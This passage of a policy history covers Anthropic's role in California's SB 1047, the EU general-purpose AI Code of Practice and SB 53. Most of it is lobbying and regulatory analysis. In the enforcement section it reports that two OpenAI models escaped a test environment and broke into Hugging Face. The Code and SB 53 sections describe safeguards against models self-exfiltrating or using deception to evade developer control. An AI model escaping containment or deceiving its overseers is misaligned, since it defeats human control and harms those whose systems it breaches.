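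Lofgren and Eshoo also praised the new public reporting requirement, which matched one of Anthropic's requests. They still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They argued that the tests and standards it relied on were too undeveloped to justify a restrictive law, and that a law covering only a few large firms would give those firms a chance to shape the rules to protect their own power. (A later section takes up that charge of regulatory capture.)

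Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" without helping universities or open-source developers. A hostile essay in From the New World argued that such basic changes should have come in April, and that Wiener had held them back to win favourable publicity late in the process. The amendments do not appear to have won over any of the bill's prominent critics.

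### Where the companies stood

On 21 August, Amodei sent Newsom a letter giving Anthropic's view of the amended bill (Anthropic, 2024). He described the bill as "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's version, which is a fair summary of the table. He now thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. He listed the arguments on each side and did not ask the governor to sign.

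He saw the main benefit in making every large developer adopt a protocol and be truthful about it. Some companies still had none, others had been vague, and nothing stopped any of them from making misleading statements about their tests. He also valued the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol, and expected the bill to push companies to invest in research on reducing risk. He thought companies like Anthropic could manage the cost of compliance.

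Amodei's largest remaining worry was the audits. The state's Government Operations Agency, which had inherited some of the abolished Division's powers, could issue only non-binding advice on protocols. But it would also write binding rules for the auditors, who had to check compliance with the entire bill, including the duty of reasonable care. Amodei feared that the agency could use the auditors to regain the detailed control it had lost. Anthropic's best reading was that this would not happen, but it found the wording ambiguous. Amodei was also uneasy about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He listed three refused requests, which concerned the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in the policy database AGORA, confirms that the 72-hour deadline was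 in the bill. Amodei thought the state could keep the burden manageable if it applied these provisions sensibly.

Amodei also wrote in the letter that transparency alone would let companies announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so the law needed "harder incentives" as well. He suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew which practices worked.

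OpenAI opposed the bill outright, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that California's bill would create an uncertain legal environment, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Amodei agreed that national security questions might in theory belong at the federal level, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies started from a similar principle, but only Anthropic treated the likely absence of a federal law as a reason for a state to go ahead. OpenAI's position was also awkward given the promises in its Preparedness Framework.

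Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta, which lets others download and build on its Llama models, warned that the bill would make California a less favourable place to develop AI. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared the goals Wiener described but worried about open-source innovation. He called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Google's subsidiary Google DeepMind had published a voluntary safety framework three months earlier, but this evidently did not make Google willing to see one required by law.

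Elon Musk supported SB 1047, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Musk ran the AI developer xAI as well as Tesla, and in 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. His support makes it harder to credit Anthropic alone with showing that someone in the industry could accept the bill.

Some AI lab employees were more sceptical of their employers than the companies' letters suggest. In June, a group of current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that corporate governance could not fix this. The staff addressed their demands to the companies, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of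 SB 1047 with a long quotation from the letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the obligations the staff considered weak.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. The amended version drew more opposition in the Senate than an earlier, stricter one, which had passed there by 32 to 1.

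In the meantime, several California Democrats in Congress had come out against the bill. Zoe Lofgren told Wiener on 7 August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that she had not expected the bill to move quickly and now felt obliged to comment. A week later, she and seven others urged Newsom to veto it if it reached him. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also criticised it. The fall in support is therefore weak evidence of whether the amendments helped, and without them the vote might have been even closer.

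Overriding a veto required two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill's supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly, so Newsom's decision was likely to be final. The Hill described weeks of scepticism about what he would do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how it chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

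For example, the bill would have covered a general chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations even if its customers used it only to write recipes, but not a much smaller model designed to work with viruses. Supporters could reply that the same chatbot might help someone build a weapon, and that its developer cannot know in advance who will use it. The June committee had accepted that 10^26 might turn out to be too high or too low, so it gave the state power to change the figure.

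Zvi Mowshowitz, an essayist who supported the bill, disputed how heavy its standards were in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that it mostly required a developer to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

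None of the changes Anthropic won addressed Newsom's stated objection. The company had accepted the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and had asked that the state only be allowed to raise them, which would have meant covering fewer models over time. In August, Amodei said it was a point in the bill's favour that it largely exempted smaller companies. Newsom may have had reasons he didn't state publicly, since much of the industry and of his own party opposed the bill. But if he meant what he wrote, he would have objected to Anthropic's preferred version for the same reason.

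After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to recommend how California should regulate AI, and Wiener later designed SB 53 to fit its findings, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. SB 53 also gave developers 15 days to report incidents, a deadline Anthropic had sought but failed to obtain in 2024.

### Did Anthropic help the bill or hurt it?

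Amodei gave his fullest account of the episode in December 2026, in his reply to a critic, which 凤凰网 translated. He recalls that the large companies detested SB 1047 far more than ordinary legislation, and that Anthropic therefore looked for a compromise. For several weeks, he writes, he spent many hours a day on the bill while running a company of 500 people. He reread it repeatedly, asked other companies about their objections, studied how laws had worked in other industries and read sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball. He then drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team, and wrote most of the July letter, which a policy employee signed.

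Amodei says Anthropic also organised an effort to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition, and he thinks it almost worked. But the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic believed it could not offer them more and still consider the bill worth supporting. Anthropic then published what he calls a letter of cautious support, and he called Newsom to repeat its position.

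This account is a participant's recollection, written more than two years later to defend his company's record. The two letters confirm the requests and the compromise, but the negotiations with other companies and the telephone call happened in private. "Support" also overstates the position in the August letter, in which Amodei never wrote that Anthropic supported the bill.

The argument that Anthropic made a doomed bill more passable depends on which stage most threatened the bill. It had little trouble in the Senate before Anthropic intervened. The Appropriations Committee might have blocked it without amendments, and Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought at the time that some of the changes could improve its chances. But Amodei's explanation focuses on a veto, which he expected unless at least one large company became neutral. The strategy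 failed to prevent one, since OpenAI, Google and Meta did not become neutral and Newsom vetoed the bill. It may still have been the best strategy available, because a stricter bill would have had no better chance if Newsom would have vetoed any version that most of the industry opposed.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises critics' charge that Anthropic systematically tried to weaken or kill strong safety rules while publicly presenting itself as supporting them. In its letter, Anthropic did oppose most enforcement before harm occurs, the new state agency and broad whistleblower protection. But the charge is wrong on one point, because Anthropic asked the state to require protocols and let companies decide what they contained.

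The same critics connect Anthropic's objection to cloud-customer checks with Amazon, which sells cloud computing and is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Removing the checks would have suited Amazon. Anthropic's stated reason, that the checks duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with the safety of developers, is also plausible, and it is impossible to tell from its letters which reason mattered more. The legislature kept the checks.

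The claim that Anthropic weakened the bill is largely right when the amended version is compared with the June text. The amendments removed most civil penalties that could apply before harm occurred. This was a serious reduction, and Anthropic had argued for most of it. Compared with no law, the amended bill would still have required the largest developers to publish safety protocols, undergo annual audits, report safety incidents within 72 hours and meet a legal duty of care. Several of those duties went beyond anything in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time.

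The critics' claim that fuller support from Anthropic could have saved the bill is harder to settle. Anthropic's support was valuable in August because the most common objection was that the bill would cripple the industry, and Anthropic was a developer saying it could comply. But it chose to qualify that message so heavily that Reuters could quote it as both an endorsement and a list of doubts. A plain request to sign would have given Newsom more political cover. However, he had also heard from OpenAI, Google, Meta and eight members of Congress, and Anthropic was then much smaller than it is now. Fuller support would probably not have been enough, though Anthropic never tried it.

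Amodei also believes that AI safety campaigners unintentionally helped build the coalition against regulation that shaped 2025 and 2026, by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a fight between camps on social media. He had already complained in his August 2024 letter that the bill's proponents paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". But the companies that opposed SB 1047 had their own reasons to resist regulation, and most of them also rejected the compromise version.

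## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2026

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, about two months before Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. It sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. These are models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act states the duties only in broad terms, so thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025 that spells out how a company can meet them. The law was already in force, but developers could still influence what it would mean in practice.

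### What the Act requires and where the Code fits in

Article 53 of the Act applies to almost every provider, or company that puts a general-purpose model on the market. These providers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

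Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. It covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as long as the harm is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Mass discrimination that caused no deaths could arguably count.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but far below California's. The experts who drafted the safety rules assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the rules, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few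 years and asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the threshold.

Companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they obey the Act by following the Code, which brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies have to prove their compliance some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof, so the Commission could in principle still find that a signatory had broken the law.

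Companies had lobbied over the Act itself before anyone began drafting the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) described a push by large technology companies, with support from major member states, to limit the rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT. The same group, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, later wrote that a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 had severely weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to the Code. If so, the companies' opponents hoped to use the Code to recover some of what they had lost in that negotiation.

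### How the experts drafted it

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on company governance.

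About 1,000 people and organisations took part. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The first two drafts appeared in November and December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May, but the Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

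The process left a thinner record than California's. No committee voted on amendments in public, so tracing a company's influence means comparing the drafts with the available lobbying papers.

### What the safety chapter asks of developers

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

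A signatory begins by writing a safety framework. For each main danger, it sets "risk tiers" based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be higher than its model has reached. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its approval, and the company must review the framework at least once a year.

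Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full risk assessment. Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population

The company must also look for other risks, using a longer list of examples that includes risks to privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, the company tests the model with methods meant to draw out the model's full ability, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

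The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case, for instance, its tests have underestimated the model. If the risks are not acceptable, it may not go ahead until it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Code does not say how large the margin must be. This avoids the problem Anthropic had with its own sixfold margin, which it could not always measure, but gives developers more room to choose a convenient one.

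The chapter's security commitment requires a company to plan, at minimum, for outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of its systems. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

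Independent evaluators must test the model too, with enough computing power, information and time to do it properly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. After release, it must give some independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules.

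By the time the model is on the market, the AI Office should have a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test, so officials can judge some of the evidence themselves. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic had asked California for 15 days for every kind of incident, so the Code is much stricter on the most serious ones than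 Anthropic had wanted a year earlier.

### What the Code took from companies and what it added

Much of this resembles Anthropic's RSP. The Code contains all five elements that METR listed in 2023, from limits on capabilities to outside checks. Anthropic wrote in its statement on the Code that the mandatory frameworks "build upon" its RSP.

Outside observers also noticed the resemblance, though not all of them welcomed it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international commitments. Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that large American companies were influencing the Code and that it might merely legitimise what they already did.

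This is probably the best evidence in the European case that a safety-focused company affected the law, because Anthropic had given officials a working example to copy. But its influence is hard to separate from everyone else's. The Act required the drafters to take international approaches into account, and they could also draw on the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and the Seoul commitments. They could have written much the same chapter from those sources without speaking to Anthropic.

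The Code also goes well beyond the early company policies. The 2023 RSP left testing and decisions to Anthropic, whereas under the Code outside evaluators take part and a regulator receives the results. The Code also lists manipulation among the risks signatories must address, while the 2023 RSP had no threshold for it. One way to meet the Code's governance terms is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

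The promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable has become more significant since the Code appeared, because Anthropic, which remains a signatory, dropped a similar pause commitment from its RSP in February 2026. The Code's version is softer because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the company has to justify those criteria to the AI Office, and its framework has to be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. A signatory would find it hard to defend loosening its framework to match a careless rival under this test, which has no counterpart in California's SB 53.

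### What changed between the drafts

Outside evaluation was among the most disputed provisions. In February 2025, Microsoft criticised the second draft in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, saying that giving evaluators engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond normal practice. The German parliament's lobby register entry, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), shows that the paper went to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February.

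The Code's third draft required an outside assessment before release unless a model was "sufficiently safe", and the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the draft had made this requirement harder to avoid. An unsigned industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, then asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. It argued that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that few people were qualified to do the work. Microsoft probably wrote the paper, because the paper's file number in the German register matches 8 April 2025, the day Microsoft's German subsidiary updated its entry, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). The German think tank interface (2025), by contrast, argued that strict third-party assessment was vital.

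The final text kept the requirement, so the industry lost on the main point. However, the exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator addresses the complaint about scarce expertise. The size of this loophole could depend on whether the shortage lasts and whether the AI Office insists on a serious search.

The companies did better on the list of compulsory risks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation carried out with the German group LobbyControl and published in April 2025, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments. Both companies used the same wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The third draft made that change. CAIDP, an AI policy group that took part in the drafting, objected that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental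 rights optional.

The request came before the change and matched it closely, which is decent evidence of influence. However, the drafters could have reached the same conclusion from the Act itself, which defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, whereas much simpler software can also discriminate. The final text partly reversed the change by including non-discrimination among the examples that companies must draw on when looking for further risks. The unsigned paper's request to remove harmful manipulation from the compulsory list failed.

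Whistleblower protection became weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is only one example of a "healthy risk culture". EU whistleblower law still applies, but the chairs said it had gaps and recommended that the AI Office open its own reporting channel. They also mentioned "challenging legal constraints" on the chapter as a whole, which may explain the change. Neither of the two papers in the German register contains a request for this change.

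The security commitment also changed. The third draft committed companies to meeting at least RAND's SL3 standard, which is meant to stop well-resourced non-state attackers. The final text lets each company define its own security goal above the minimum and replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same result. Microsoft had asked in February for security rules that were less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes.

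Some changes went against the companies. The law firm Freshfields found that the final copyright chapter was considerably stricter than the third draft, because firm commitments had replaced promises of "best efforts". Corporate Europe Observatory had reported that technology companies resisted the copyright rules more strongly than anything else in the Code, so their lobbying did not weaken the text with every draft.

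### Evidence of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers. They found that the AI Office invited model providers to special workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to sources, never received the minutes they had been promised.

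Those other organisations took part in working groups and crowded online plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. Participants could not speak freely or write comments during the meetings, but they could react with emojis. The organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19.

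The investigators also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and another member of the consortium belonged to Accenture, which works with several of the big model providers. In June, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups were taking a complaint about these ties to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but he considered them politically problematic.

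Campaigners against corporate lobbying wrote the investigation and published it before the final text existed. An invitation list shows who could speak to the chairs but not what anyone said. The documents provide the strongest evidence on Google and Microsoft and no evidence of Anthropic's position. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was less critical of the arrangements, telling the investigators they were a possible compromise because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

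A more serious allegation came at the end of June, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest text only to them. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have had good sources, but the article cites no documents and does not name the companies. In July, several members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in a letter quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that most providers "reportedly received the full text" of the final draft while Parliament was not consulted. They also objected to late cuts in public transparency and to weaker rules on assessing risk. The word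 "reportedly" suggests that they were relying on others, perhaps the same sources as Nemitz and Oueslati.

The Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in June that the groups were still waiting for a response. The Commission had announced the workshops publicly when it released the third draft, saying that it would offer dedicated ones to model providers and to member states, and that the chairs planned others for civil society and for businesses that use the models. In their closing statement, the safety chairs said that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts and had made "difficult trade-offs", but they did not address the claim about early access to the text.

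### What each company wanted

Google and Microsoft left the clearest record. Besides the change on discrimination, both opposed copyright rules that would have required them to demonstrate compliance. Microsoft also objected to six-monthly reports on whether companies' safety measures were adequate. The final Code reduced the review of frameworks to once a year but kept six-monthly updates for the most capable models. Meta was the most hostile, telling officials in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation in the EU.

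Trade groups mostly asked for a shorter and more flexible Code. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve associations found the third draft encouraging but still too heavy on reporting. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, said in a press release quoted by Andrews that the final version was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. But BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the final version's flexibility and protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

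The American government also put pressure on the Commission, sending it a letter against the Code through the US mission to the EU in April 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Companies that wanted a weaker text could present their demands as a way to avoid a dispute with Washington.

OpenAI's aims are much less clear. The Bundestag lobby register's *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2026) records only that the company wants innovative and competitive AI regulation in Germany and Europe, which would fit almost any position on the Code.

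Anthropic lists the Code among the measures it has advocated for and was invited to the workshops. It has not said what it asked the drafters to change, so its requests cannot be publicly compared with the results. In its July 2025 statement, it praised transparency and flexibility in general terms. Its example of useful flexibility was the RSP update that clarified which attackers its security had to stop. That update, made in May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from that group. The Code requires every signatory's security goal to cover insiders but does not specify how skilled they might be.

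Anthropic may have argued for stricter rules, looser ones, or some of each. In California it published a detailed letter, which made it possible to attribute particular changes to the company. In Brussels, critics cannot show that Anthropic weakened the Code, and Anthropic has offered no evidence that it strengthened it. The invitation list shows that Anthropic had the same formal access as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The workshops were open to companies that built large models, whatever their views on safety, so Anthropic's mission evidently was not the reason it was invited.

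### Who signed, and why

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta is not on the list. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Meta's top lobbyist had threatened not to sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the company had ruled out signing as early as February 2025, months before the final text was available.

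A signature is weak evidence that a company shaped the Code or even liked it. Anthropic announced that it would sign 12 days before the legal duties took effect. After that date, it had to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not it signed, and following the Code was the simplest way to show that it did so. Google and Microsoft had opposed parts of the text and probably signed for similar reasons. Anthropic's support would have been more informative if it had endorsed specific strict provisions, such as compulsory outside evaluation, while other companies were trying to remove them.

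The prospect of companies signing the Code may have influenced it more than their signatures did. The Commission wanted the big companies to join, and a civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if they refused. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that this let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. They thought the Commission overestimated the risk of a refusal, because it could adopt the Code without the companies and make it the official way to assess compliance. Amodei describes a similar pattern with California's SB 53, where the bill's author made concessions to win over reluctant companies. In both places, a developer known to favour regulation had less bargaining power than one that might withhold its support.

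By signing, Anthropic accepted outside evaluation, reports to a regulator and short deadlines for reporting incidents, none of which its first RSP had required. It also gained legal certainty, and rivals without a strong safety programme now had to fund one. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He was also among the MEPs who complained about the late changes.

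Signatories have some influence over how the Code works in practice because they sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it consistently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter could also shape expectations for frontier AI outside Europe, and OpenAI later asked California to accept compliance with the European rules in place of the state's own.

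### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

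Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from that day. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) found that only 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. A year earlier, the safety chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, with much higher pay for technical experts. With so few people, the regulator will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it, which makes the quality of the model reports and the independence of outside evaluators more important.

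OpenAI confirmed that two of its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If he was right, the AI Office received no report before the public learned of the incident. OpenAI could still have been within the Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the complaint does not prove that it broke its commitments.

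The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative during the first year but writes that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs had recommended, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

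Officials are still working out what some of the commitments mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the commitment on dividing responsibility for risk within a company and gives providers a detailed checklist. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism that month of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. It also reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had pledged that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition to international regulation.

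## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025–2026

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to advise California on regulating frontier AI. One was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Senator Scott Wiener based a much narrower bill, SB 53, on their advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's governor used SB 53 as a model for changes to her state's bill, the RAISE Act. Anthropic says it helped pass both bills.

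### The working group's advice

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, sets out a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and risk assessments, and outsiders would be able to check it. The report uses the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as an example of why the public needs access to companies' own evidence.

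The group recommended protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators some legal protection, and creating a system for reporting incidents, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also advised lawmakers to make any thresholds easy to revise, but did not endorse a particular bill. The report names 24 reviewers of its March draft, mostly academics, and lists none as working for an AI developer. Companies could still comment because the group took public feedback on the draft, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

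In a statement printed in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Wiener's office described the bill as drawing on the group's recommendations. The timing supports this. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener's February version was largely about whistleblowers, which disappointed some AI safety advocates. By 8 July, three weeks after the group's final report, the bill also required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

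### What SB 53 requires

Legislators kept changing the bill until 5 September, so many news reports give figures that never became law. The figures here come from the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counted five large developers when Newsom signed the law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

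A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
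- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it uses them only for biological risks.

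The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the change.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

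Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

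SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The rules don't cover contractors or most other staff, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53.

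SB 53 protects employees who report a danger before anyone gets hurt, but the danger must be catastrophic in scale, which leaves out many serious safety problems. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* claims that the protection applies only after harm has occurred, which the enacted text does not support.

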